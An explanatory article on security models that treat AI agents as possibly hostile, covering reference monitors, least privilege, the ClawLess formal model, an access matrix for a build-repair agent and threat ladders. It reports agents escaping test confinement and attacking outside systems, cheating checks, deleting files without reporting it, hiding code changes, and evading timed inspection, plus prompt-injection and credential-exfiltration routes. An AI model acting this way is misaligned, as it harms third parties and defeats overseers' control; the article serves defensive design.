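# Security models for AI agents that assume the agent itself may be hostile

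## What a security model is, and what changes when the agent is not trusted

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that feeds it text and carries out the actions it requests. A security model for an agent specifies what the agent may do to the computer system it runs in, which parts of that system enforce those limits, and what must be true for the limits to hold. Much of the research on agent security tries to make the language model resist bad instructions through training or careful prompting. Another approach, borrowed from operating systems, assumes that the agent may be hostile, whether because of an outsider's manipulation, a fault in training or a plain error. The cause doesn't affect the security guarantees, because they must all come from ordinary software and hardware outside the agent.

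### How an agent works

On its own, a language model can only take in text and produce text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, opens files and contacts websites for it. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails as parts of the harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on the working folder and the user's request. The model answers with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

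A model's context is everything it can currently read. In Codex, the context grows with every step, and when it passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a condensed version so that work can continue. Codex tags each item with a role that indicates how much weight it should get, but the model still reads the user's request, a file and a stranger's web page as one stream of text. Anyone who can get text into the context can therefore try to give the agent orders, which security researchers call prompt injection.

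Codex also gives the model written instructions about which folders it may write to and when to ask for permission. These instructions influence the model but can't force it to comply. Limits are enforced by the sandbox, a confined environment for running commands. Bolin pointed out that the Codex sandbox covered only the command tool that Codex supplied, and tools from other providers had to enforce their own limits.

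### Threats, policies and guarantees

A claim that a system is secure has to specify the attacker. A threat model states what the attacker can do, which components the defender relies on, and what is out of scope. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for running agents on something like an operating system, has a typical threat model. It assumes that the attacker cannot extract the private keys of the system's core, and it excludes physical attacks and attacks that measure timing or power use. If an assumption is false, the guarantees that depend on it no longer hold.

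A policy is the explicit set of rules about which actions and information flows the system allows. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities and smaller companies, adds that an authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and that nothing the agent reads during a task can widen it. The paper also says that an agent's attempt at a forbidden action does not violate security if something stops the action before it takes effect.

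A security guarantee then has the form of a conditional. If the assumptions of the threat model hold and the enforcing parts work, no forbidden action takes effect, whatever the agent tries. That is a different kind of claim from a test result. If an agent withstands a hundred attacks, its owner has learned something about those hundred. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, made the same complaint about "tiger teams", groups of experts who tried to break into a system to test it. A team that gets in has found a flaw. A team that fails leaves the security of the system unknown. (At the time of the report, no known team had failed.)

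A guarantee also covers only what the policy covers. *AgentKernel* classifies a bad decision that breaks no rule as a reliability problem, not a security problem. This distinction is defensible, but it leaves a good deal of possible harm outside the guarantee, since a hostile agent would look first for damage that the rules permit.

### The reference monitor and the principles around it

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, some with none, to share one computer. Until then its defences had mostly kept outsiders out. Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run any program he liked.

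Anderson (1972) argued in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that the commercial systems of the day were not secure, even though they protected users from each other's faulty programs. They gave limited protection against accidents and almost none against deliberate attack. Their designers had considered only a friendly environment.

The panel's remedy was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user or program may do. One can picture the list as a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and entries such as "read" or "write". The panel set three requirements:

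- The monitor must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker would simply change it.
- It must run on every access. If some program can skip the check, that program becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without that, nobody has grounds for believing that it works in all cases.

Anderson's example of a failure was the Honeywell HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write data on a device, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not run on every access. If the operating system is counted as part of the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too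 many to verify.

Anderson acknowledged that the concept assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that someone has physically secured the machine and protected its communications, and that the hardware works.

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines the *trusted computing base (TCB)* as all the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms responsible for enforcing a security policy. "Trusted" here means that the security guarantee depends on a component, whether or not the component deserves that trust. For an agent, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the sandbox, the reference monitor and the policy itself in the TCB, but excludes the model and most tools.

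*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. They have lasted well, and Levchenko still showed the original page to a university computer security class in *Principles* (2017). Four of them matter most for agents.

Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder extended this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They distrusted any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since.

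Least privilege means that every program and user works with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs. The original reason for it was mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Limiting privileges matters more when the agent is hostile, because an attacker then holds every privilege the agent has. Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app. A phone app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. An agent gets a new task each time, in everyday language, and the task may change as the work goes on.

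Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses anything no rule allows. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets through something that should be blocked, and normal use may never reveal it. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, for a similar reason. Ordinary users do not try improper routes, so flaws that open such routes stay hidden until someone inspects the code line by line, which is practical only for small programs.

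### Treating the model as an unknown process

An operating system runs programs it knows nothing about. It gives each running program, or process, some memory and a fixed set of system calls, which are requests to the core of the operating system, and it must survive any sequence of calls a hostile process might make. The central idea in security models for agents is to put the language model in the place of that process. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes this position. It assumes nothing about how the model behaves or how well it resists manipulation, and it also treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted computing base (TCB).

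Other papers reach the same conclusion in different ways. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares the model to a user whom a fraudster can trick into installing malicious software. An operating system should stay secure even when that happens. *Parallax* (2026) treats the agent and any agents it starts as fully untrusted. A separate engine, whose code and rules no agent can modify, decides which proposed actions go ahead.

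A rule in the prompt cannot be guaranteed to hold. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that the rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it is meant to control, so that text can override the rule, however careful the wording or the training. Moving the check outside the model is necessary but not enough. The check must also cover every path, and if the checker is a second language model, it still reads text that the agent controls.

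Training is still useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* grants that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks and leave less for other defences to stop. But it argues that they can't be the only barrier, mostly because of their track record. Attackers repeatedly got past the defences of image-recognition models, and they have since done the same to language models without much extra effort. This record doesn't prove that a robust model is impossible, but it means that anyone who wants to base a guarantee on a model's robustness has to show that the model is robust.

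Another objection is that a capable enough agent will break the outer barrier too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their confinement and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* traces the escape partly to incomplete mediation. On that reading, the principle was sound but the implementation fell short. This seems right, but other organizations can take only limited reassurance from a principle that a leading laboratory failed to put into practice.

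### ClawLess

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns the hostile-agent assumption into a formal model. It assumes the worst case, in which agents can attack any security mechanism and will eventually turn malicious. The model expresses security rules in terms of entities (the files, processes, network connections and other things the rules govern), scopes (zones with different levels of trust) and permissions, which can change depending on what the agent has already done. Software then translates the rules into checks on the agent's system calls.

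Later sections examine these parts one at a time. ClawLess is a convenient guide because it states them all compactly in one place. The evidence for its design is thinner, because Lu and colleagues argue for it but report no trial in which agents attacked it. Their phrase "formally verified policies" means that a program called a solver checks that a given set of permissions obeys the general rules. This is useful, but it does not establish that the software enforcing the permissions is free of faults.

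### The running example: repairing a build

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing build. A build is the automatic procedure that turns source code into a working program. The agent has five things to work with, each with an ordinary use.

| What the agent has | Why the repair may need it | What a hostile agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The source repository | To find and correct the fault | Hide a flaw in the code, destroy work, or make the build pass by deleting the tests that fail |
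| A file of credentials (passwords and access keys) | To log in to private services that the build uses | Copy the keys and use them for other purposes, or after the task ends |
| A package service, which supplies ready-made software components | To fetch a missing component | Bring in a harmful component, or use the service to reach places that the agent cannot reach directly |
| Outbound network access | To read documentation and download files | Send out code and credentials, or attack other machines |
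| The ability to run downloaded scripts | To install and run build tools | Run hostile code with all of the agent's own permissions |

A human developer would normally have all of this, and granting any single item does not look reckless. Much of the danger comes from combinations. Reading the credentials leaks nothing by itself, and a network connection is harmless if the agent knows no secrets, but an agent with both can send the credentials anywhere.

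*Scaling Managed Agents* describes a credentials problem in Anthropic's own service for hosting agents. The first design ran the code that the model Claude wrote in the same container as the credentials. A prompt injection only had to persuade Claude to read its environment, and an attacker with those credentials could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic's engineers objected to issuing keys with narrower permissions because this relies on a guess about what Claude cannot do with a limited key, and the guess gets worse as Claude improves. They instead put the credentials where the code could not reach them. For a source repository, the system uses the key while setting up the sandbox, so the agent can then fetch and submit code without handling the key. For many other services, a proxy takes the credentials from a vault outside the sandbox and makes the call.

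According to *AgentKernel*, mediation is incomplete if the agent keeps credentials or direct access to files outside the checked routes. In the build example, a copied key works from any machine that can reach the service, so a monitor on the developer's computer would miss its use on another machine. The hidden flaw in the source code is a different problem because the agent needs permission to edit the code, and a rule about who may write to which file does not separate sabotaged repairs from honest ones.

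## What the model assumes about the agent, and how other threat models differ

ClawLess, by Lu and colleagues, assumes that "AI agents are capable of conducting sophisticated attacks against any security mechanisms" and that they "will eventually be lured to become malicious."

They make the first assumption because nobody can be sure that an agent able to do complicated work for its owner won't use the same skill to attack the sandbox. It may not even need much skill, because a web page could describe an unpublished flaw in the agent's container in enough detail for the agent to exploit it. They make the second assumption because no theory of machine learning guarantees how a model will behave, and agents constantly read material that nobody has checked.

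Taken literally, the first assumption means the agent can break any mechanism, including ClawLess. Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by also assuming that the software and hardware enforcing their rules have no vulnerabilities. They admit that no such software or hardware exists, and they try to come close by keeping the enforcing part small. A more careful version of the first assumption would be that the agent may try any attack and will find any flaw within its reach, so a mechanism with no reachable flaw could still be secure.

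The second assumption is also slightly weaker than it looks, because "lured" suggests an outside cause and "eventually" allows for an early period of good behaviour. Lu and colleagues run downloaded scripts in an extra sandbox partly to prolong that period. In a strict worst-case design, the delay would not count as protection, though the extra sandbox may still limit the damage a script can do.

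Lu and colleagues leave three kinds of attack out of scope:

- **Denial of service**, such as filling the disk or using up the processor. Their reason is that agents turn malicious anyway, and presumably no monitor can make a hostile agent do its job.
- **Bugs in the software the agent runs on**, such as the JavaScript system Node.js. This exclusion costs little. That software sits in the container with the agent and already counts as untrusted, so an attacker who takes it over should gain nothing beyond what the agent had.
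- **Attacks on the processor's internal workings**, such as Spectre and Meltdown, which can reveal memory that a program has no right to read. This is the exclusion that matters most, because an agent capable of sophisticated attacks is exactly the attacker who would try them. Anyone relying on the guarantee needs a separate reason to think that these attacks won't work on the machine in question.

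### Assuming nothing instead

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* starts from a weaker premise. It leaves open whether the model has its own goals, cheats on its tasks or carries a backdoor (hidden behaviour that someone planted in it). The security argument should hold for any model inside the boundary.

A guarantee that holds whatever the agent tries does not depend on how likely each action is. ClawLess has to establish this kind of guarantee, so its proof does not use its forecast that the agent will eventually turn malicious. The forecast only bears on whether the protection is worthwhile. An agnostic model, which makes no such forecast, therefore seems preferable, because it supports the same guarantee and an agent that stays honest for ten years would not refute it.

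However, the evidence for the agnostic version is narrower than its claim. In all eleven attacks the paper analyses, outsiders manipulated an agent. For an agent that is hostile without outside manipulation, the paper relies on its general argument and one incident, the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

### What ordinary software security takes for granted

Traditional defences are designed for predictable software. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a system checks a program's or user's identity once, grants fixed permissions, and then allows anything they cover. The system doesn't check why the program is requesting the data, what it did earlier or who will receive the result. This suits a payroll program better than an agent, whose tasks keep changing.

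Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, that permission has long been used as a substitute for trust. An agent authorised to read email can use the same permission to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no verifier can tell in advance, for every agent, whether it will ever exceed its permissions. If such a verifier existed, it could be used to determine whether any computer program stops on a given input. Someone could write an agent that only simulates the program on that input and, if the program stops, deletes the system's files without permission. The verifier's verdict on this agent would reveal whether the program stops. Alan Turing proved that no method can decide this for all programs, so the verifier cannot exist.

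The proof is sound, but it shows less than Shi and colleagues want it to. It applies equally to ordinary programs, so the problem it identifies isn't specific to agents. It rules out a verifier that is right about every possible agent, but not one that is right about some. It also concerns prediction, and a reference monitor can refuse a request to delete the files when the agent makes it, without having to predict it. If anything, the result supports checking actions as they happen.

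### Where the harm can start

In January 2026 the US standards agency asked the public for advice on securing agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) set aside the flaws that agents share with other software and divided the remaining risks into three groups. The accompanying announcement, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, put the division more plainly:

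- **Hostile data.** The model is sound but reads something that an attacker wrote, as in prompt injection.
- **Insecure models.** Someone tampered with the model before anyone deployed it.
- **Harm without hostile input.** Nobody attacked anything, and the model still does damage, for instance by satisfying the letter of its task while defeating the purpose, or by pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

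The two documents classify data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data, differently. The formal notice groups it with prompt injection as an attack through data, while the announcement puts it under insecure models. The announcement's classification is more useful to a defender who receives the finished model, because the hostile data is no longer present and only its effect on the model remains.

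Most published threat models cover only some of these threats. Shi and colleagues assume a highly capable attacker who controls prompts, retrieved documents and tool descriptions, but they exclude poisoned training unless it shows up as a weakness while the agent runs. A defence built on that threat model may work very well against the attacks it covers but give no protection against a model that is already hostile when deployed.

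### Six adversaries compared

Defenders often use tools made for several older adversaries that partly resemble the worst-case agent. Each of these tools relies on the adversary being limited in some way.

| Case | Who is hostile | What they know | Do they adapt? | Copies acting together | Does punishment deter them? | Usual defence, and what it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy software | Nobody | Nothing | No | Every copy has the bug, but copies do not cooperate | No | Testing, which relies on normal use resembling the tests |
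| Malware | Its author | What the author knew at release, plus what the program reports back | Mainly when the author updates it | Often thousands, under one author's control | Perhaps the author | Scanning for known malware, which relies on new samples resembling old ones |
| Outside attacker using prompt injection | Whoever wrote the planted text | What an outsider can learn or guess about the agent | Yes, between attempts | One text can reach many agents | Perhaps, if someone can identify the attacker | Filtering inputs, which relies on hostile text being recognisable |
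| Poisoned model | Whoever tampered with it | The trigger, but usually few details of the later deployment | Little, since training fixes the planted behaviour | Every copy of the model | Perhaps the poisoner | Vetting suppliers and testing the model, which relies on the tests setting off the hidden behaviour |
| Human insider | An employee | A great deal about systems, habits and colleagues | Yes | Usually one, sometimes a few | Often | Logs and divided duties, which rely on fear of discovery and on colleagues refusing to collude |
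| Worst-case agent | The agent, whatever the cause | Everything it has read or can find out, including the rules | Yes, at every step | As many as the system runs | No | Checks outside the agent, which rely on the trusted computing base working and on every action passing through it |

Companies that build agents tend to compare them to insiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, mentions that agents inside an organisation can pose insider threats. The comparison fits as far as access goes. Like an employee, the agent has legitimate credentials and works behind the outer defences, and it may know the rules in detail. Codex, for example, tells the model which folders it may write to.

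Agents and human employees differ in how punishment affects them. A bank can let an accountant move large sums partly because an accountant who steals them risks prison, so the bank's logs help deter theft as well as record it. An agent's log helps investigators work out what happened, but a worst-case model can't assume that the log deters the agent. Penalising bad conduct in training may improve the next version, but it doesn't restrain the agent that is running now. A company that moves a job from a person to an agent and keeps the same controls therefore loses some of its protection, possibly without noticing.

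Agents also differ from employees in how easily several can be subverted together. A dishonest employee has to find accomplices and risks exposure each time they approach someone. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a text that subverts one will probably subvert the rest. Dividing a sensitive job between two copies therefore may not make fraud harder the way dividing it between two employees does.

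### A ladder of adversaries

A proof about agent security covers some set of possible agents. If it covers a large set, it also covers every smaller set inside it, but the reverse doesn't hold. It helps to arrange the possibilities roughly from weak to strong:

1. **Mistaken.** The agent tries to do its job and gets something wrong.
2. **Injected.** The agent behaves well until it reads hostile text, and then follows it.
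3. **Hostile on a fixed schedule.** The agent does harm at times, or in response to triggers, that someone settled beforehand, whatever the defences do.
4. **Hostile and adaptive.** The agent watches how the system responds and chooses its next action accordingly.
5. **Hostile and coordinated.** Several adaptive agents work towards the same harmful end.

The order is approximate. An outsider who sees what an injected agent did and then rewrites the planted text is adaptive, even though the model itself is not hostile. But a defence that works at one level can fail at the next level up.

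One way to prevent accidents is to list the dangerous commands and require a person's approval for them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how this failed in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The list covered many commands that could send data to unknown destinations but omitted a common network diagnostic. It was still complete enough for accidents, because an agent acting in good faith would hardly ever leak a password through such a command. But an agent following planted instructions could, and in this case one did.

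Some designs track where each piece of data came from and prevent untrusted data from influencing what the agent does. The Frontier Model Forum describes one of them, CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a program and runs it in a special interpreter. The interpreter tracks the origin of every value, so untrusted text cannot take over the commands. This protection does not help if the model writing the program has a backdoor that activates on a certain date, because the harmful commands then come from the approved source and involve no untrusted text. The interpreter would still enforce any explicit rules its owner gave it.

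**Fixed-schedule and adaptive agents.** Suppose a reviewer inspects all of an agent's actions during one hour in ten, picked at random. An agent that does harm in twenty different hours escapes notice with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so the reviewer catches it 88 per cent of the time. This assumes that the timing of the harm is independent of the timing of the inspections. If inspection slightly slows the agent's tool calls, an adaptive agent can notice the delay and behave until the calls speed up again. The reviewer's chance of catching it then falls to nearly zero, even at the same inspection rate.

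A security proof that covers one adaptive agent may not hold when several agents coordinate. In the example of the broken build, the developer could divide the work between an agent that can read the credentials but has no network access and another that downloads packages but has no access to the credentials. Separate proofs could show that neither agent can leak a key on its own, however it adapts. But if both can write to the same package cache, the first can leave the key there for the second to send out. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, supposedly isolated agents communicated through a shared package service.

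Having many agents can add risk even when they don't conspire. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions, and reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check, spread through it. Of the agents who saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 per cent of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, against 32 per cent if they had seen nothing.

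In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Suppose that a company uses two agents to check the work of a third, and that these rates carry over. If the three agents were independent, all of them would cheat in eight cases in a million (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02). If the two checkers copy the first agent at the higher rate, all three would cheat in about four cases in a thousand (0.02 × 0.44 × 0.44). That is nearly 500 times as often, even without a plot or a hostile agent, and real coordination could only increase the rate.

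### How often agents misbehave

Measurements from 2026 leave no doubt that agents break rules. How often they do so depends heavily on the model and the setting.

The security startup Gray Swan gave agents 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which they cheated. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8 per cent and GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1 per cent, and two recent Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, at 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run that resembles the build example, an agent was asked to free space in a shared build cache. It deleted a large file that another team was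 still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Even at the lowest of these rates, 0.8 per cent a run, an agent has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in a hundred runs, if the runs are independent and resemble Gray Swan's scenarios. It is doubtful that any particular company's runs resemble those scenarios, so its real rate could be higher or lower.

Such tests may also miscount cheats, because detecting one usually takes a person or another language model, and Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable. Efroni builds known loopholes into the tasks so that software can tell for certain when an agent has used one. This makes the count trustworthy for those loopholes, but a person or model still has to judge whether an agent has cheated in other ways.

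In tests of hacking skill by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), all five models cheated, meaning that they left the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted them to cheat, and AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may have missed cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that when AISI asked the models about the behaviour afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. The Decoder, a news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain all of the cheating.

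Unintended actions during ordinary work are more informative than those in tests of hacking skill, which invite aggressive behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) grouped such cases into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and evaded the limits of its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the incidents it disclosed in July and September.

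Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test, in which AISI deliberately switched on internet access and some safeguards were switched off. It reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

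A company could not apply either rate, four in 481 million or nine in 43, to its own agents. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so Claude had little chance in those runs to break into anything outside. The 43 runs came from a hacking exercise in which the agent could reach outside systems. In both sets, serious harm followed when an agent with a demanding goal could reach outside systems and only its instructions were supposed to stop it.

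On a single day in August 2026, OpenAI disclosed two more cases of its models escaping tests, and one of its agents had broken into a real website (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

Everyday complaints describe milder problems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model sorted the reports, and nobody has verified the events. The largest category, at 43 per cent, is overeagerness, where the agent did more than its user wanted. About 41 per cent of the incidents did no real damage, and 3.4 per cent were severe. The reports can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many tasks went well, but they suggest that most trouble with agents belongs on the lowest rung of the ladder.

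There is less evidence for the upper rungs. Anthropic found that in the four break-ins Claude never strayed from its assigned exercise, and never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done. In some cases it tried to stop. A mistaken belief explains only part of the behaviour, though. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic has also published case studies in which models acted against a user's instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model. They altered records and hid a change to code, which is closer to what people usually mean by malice.

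ClawLess assumes that the agent will eventually be malicious. "Eventually" is easy to defend, because an agent with any fixed chance of misbehaving on each run will almost certainly misbehave over enough runs. "Malicious" goes further than the evidence, since most of the recorded cases look like an agent pursuing its assigned task too hard. The difference hardly matters for the security guarantee, because a stolen credential is equally compromised whatever the agent's motive.

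The assumption that agents can attack any mechanism goes beyond the current evidence, at least for well-built mechanisms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a search of recent internal evaluations for sandbox escapes. In evaluations run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tools, the search found no model that had broken through the boundary to outside resources. It did find models using various configuration mistakes. This fits the more careful version of the assumption, in which the agent finds whatever flaw it can reach. It also suggests that, for now, defenders should worry more about configuration mistakes than about agents breaking through the sandbox itself.

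### The cost of assuming the worst

Treating every agent as a saboteur looks wasteful if most agents behave well most of the time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that controls outside the model can require engineering effort and reduce speed and usefulness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar every day from the user's inbox. The agent is useful because it doesn't ask each time, and withdrawing its permissions after every task would remove that benefit. The Forum doubts that fixed rules alone can balance security and usefulness, and suggests adding classifiers that catch many attacks but aren't guaranteed to catch all of them.

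Measured rates of misbehaviour also support the objection. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the findings of the company's own monitoring. The model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of its responses and made unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002 per cent, rates that few human workforces could match.

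One reply is that an average failure rate is the wrong measure when somebody is trying to cause the failure. A rate of 0.01 per cent is an average over the situations the model happened to meet, but an attacker who plants text in a package's documentation creates the situation and will keep rewriting the text until it works. Even at that rate, a model giving a million responses a day could circumvent restrictions up to a hundred times daily. The Decoder also reports a warning from AISI that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat no more often, because their methods may be harder to detect and more damaging when they succeed.

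A compromise would be to extend trust as the agent earns it. Shi and colleagues propose to allow an action only if

*T* / *R* ≥ *θ*,

where *T* measures how far the system trusts the agent's information and intentions at that moment, *R* measures how destructive the action could be, and *θ* is a safety margin. When the ratio is high the agent proceeds alone, in a middle range a person has to confirm, and below that the system refuses. This is sensible against mistakes and many injections, since an agent that has just read a dubious web page would lose some of its freedom. It is much weaker against an adaptive agent. Such an agent can behave impeccably to keep *T* high and then spend the trust on one destructive action. The worst-case assumption amounts to setting *T* to zero. The rule then forbids everything, so a worst-case design has to ask something else, namely which actions the owner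 could tolerate even from an enemy.

Assuming that the agent may be hostile is often less burdensome than it sounds, because the burden depends on the particular restrictions, which vary a great deal. Keeping credentials in a vault outside the sandbox, as Anthropic does for its hosted agents, takes engineering work but hardly limits what the agent can do for its user. Cutting off the network altogether would prevent many tasks. Tran and colleagues suggest sorting requests by risk. Fixed rules outside the agent would decide the cases they can settle, and a slower assessment of context, assisted by a language model, would decide the rest. That assessment has the weaknesses of whatever makes it, so a designer who takes the worst case seriously would not use it for irreversible actions.

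The objection is strongest when a hostile agent could do little harm. For example, an agent might repair the build of a public project in a container that the developer will delete afterwards, with no credentials and no way to publish its changes. The developer can read the repair before using it. If the same agent can also sign and publish releases, a single bad run could affect everyone who installs the software, even after a thousand good runs.

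## Entities: naming everything the agent can touch

The damage a hostile agent can do depends on what it can reach, so a security model starts by listing those things. The standard way to organise the list is the access matrix, the table of permissions that a reference monitor consults. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) gave the matrix a row for each domain and a column for each object. A domain is a setting in which a program runs with certain powers, such as one user's account. An object is anything that needs protection, such as a file, a running program or a terminal.

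Some entries let a domain change the matrix itself. A domain with "owner" access to a file can give any other domain access to it, and a domain with "control" over another can remove entries from the other's row. An agent that owns a file could therefore, without breaking any rule, give access to a script it has downloaded.

Lampson treated the choice of objects as a convention that each system's designer sets according to what needs protecting. If the designer leaves something out, no rule in the matrix covers it.

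### Entities, attributes and permissions in ClawLess

Lu and colleagues call the objects entities and sort them by type:

*E* = *E*_file ⊔ *E*_proc ⊔ *E*_socket ⊔ *E*_dev ⊔ ⋯

The square union sign means that the sets do not overlap, so every entity has exactly one type. A socket is one end of a network connection, and a device is a piece of hardware such as a disk.

An attribute is a function that assigns a value to an entity, such as a file's path or a process's identification number. Attributes let one rule cover many entities. For example, the rule

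Path(*e*) ∈ {/secure/*} ⇒ *P*(*e*, Agent) = ∅

is meant to keep the agent away from everything in the folder /secure. *P*(*e*, Agent) is the cell of the matrix for entity *e* and the agent.

There are five permissions, and their meaning depends on the type of entity:

| Permission | File | Directory | Process | Socket | Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Read the contents | List the contents | Exchange data with it | Receive | Depends on the device |
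| Write | Change the contents | Create and delete items | Exchange data with it | Send | Depends on the device |
| Append | Add without overwriting | Create items only | – | – | Depends on the device |
| NoExecute | Must not run it | – | Must not start further processes | – | Depends on the device |
| Visible | Refer to it | Refer to it | Refer to it | Refer to it | Refer to it |

NoExecute is odd because it is a prohibition in a list of permissions. Lu and colleagues want more trusted parts of the system to always hold more permissions. But foreign code runs with the powers of the program that executes it, so more trusted parts should execute less of it. Replacing "execute" with its opposite keeps the ordering consistent.

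The drawback is that an empty set no longer means "nothing allowed". Taken literally, the rule for /secure lets the agent run programs in that folder, because the rule's empty set doesn't include NoExecute. It also contradicts another ClawLess rule, which gives the agent NoExecute on every entity so that downloaded scripts run only in a sandbox. Replacing ∅ with {NoExecute} is an easy fix, and a solver that checked both rules together would detect the conflict.

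**Credentials** get a rule of their own:

Credential(*e*) ⇒ *P*(*e*, Agent) = Visible

The agent can refer to a key but can't read or change it. The key never enters the context, so the agent can't leak it or keep a copy. To log in with the key, the agent needs a component outside its control, like the proxy Anthropic built for its hosted agents. Lu and colleagues don't describe such a component. In their mapping to system calls, Visible covers only calls that return facts about an entity, such as a file's size.

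Visible keeps the key secret but doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. If the key can delete packages and the proxy forwards any request, the agent can delete packages. The proxy must also send each key only to fixed destinations, because otherwise the agent could ask it to log in to a server that records passwords.

Lu and colleagues group the entities, attributes and permissions available to an agent in a triple, *C* = (*E*, *A*, *P*), and add a set of rules that the triple must satisfy. Confusingly, they also use *C* for the agent's context, writing *e* ∈ *C* when the contents of *e* have entered the context. A file that the agent may read but has not yet read is in the first *C* but not the second.

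### A matrix for the build repair

For the agent that repairs a failing build, the developer might fill in the matrix like this, with entities as rows to save space:

| Entity | Agent | Downloaded script in its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Source files | Read, Write, NoExecute, Visible | Read, Visible |
| Test files | Read, NoExecute, Visible | Read, Visible |
| Build log | Read, Append, NoExecute, Visible | Append, Visible |
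| Credential file | NoExecute, Visible | NoExecute |
| The downloaded script | Read, NoExecute, Visible | Read, Visible |
| Connection to the package service | Read, Write, Visible | None |
| Other outbound connections | None | None |

The table omits NoExecute for connections, where it has no meaning. The script has no permission that the agent lacks, as ClawLess requires.

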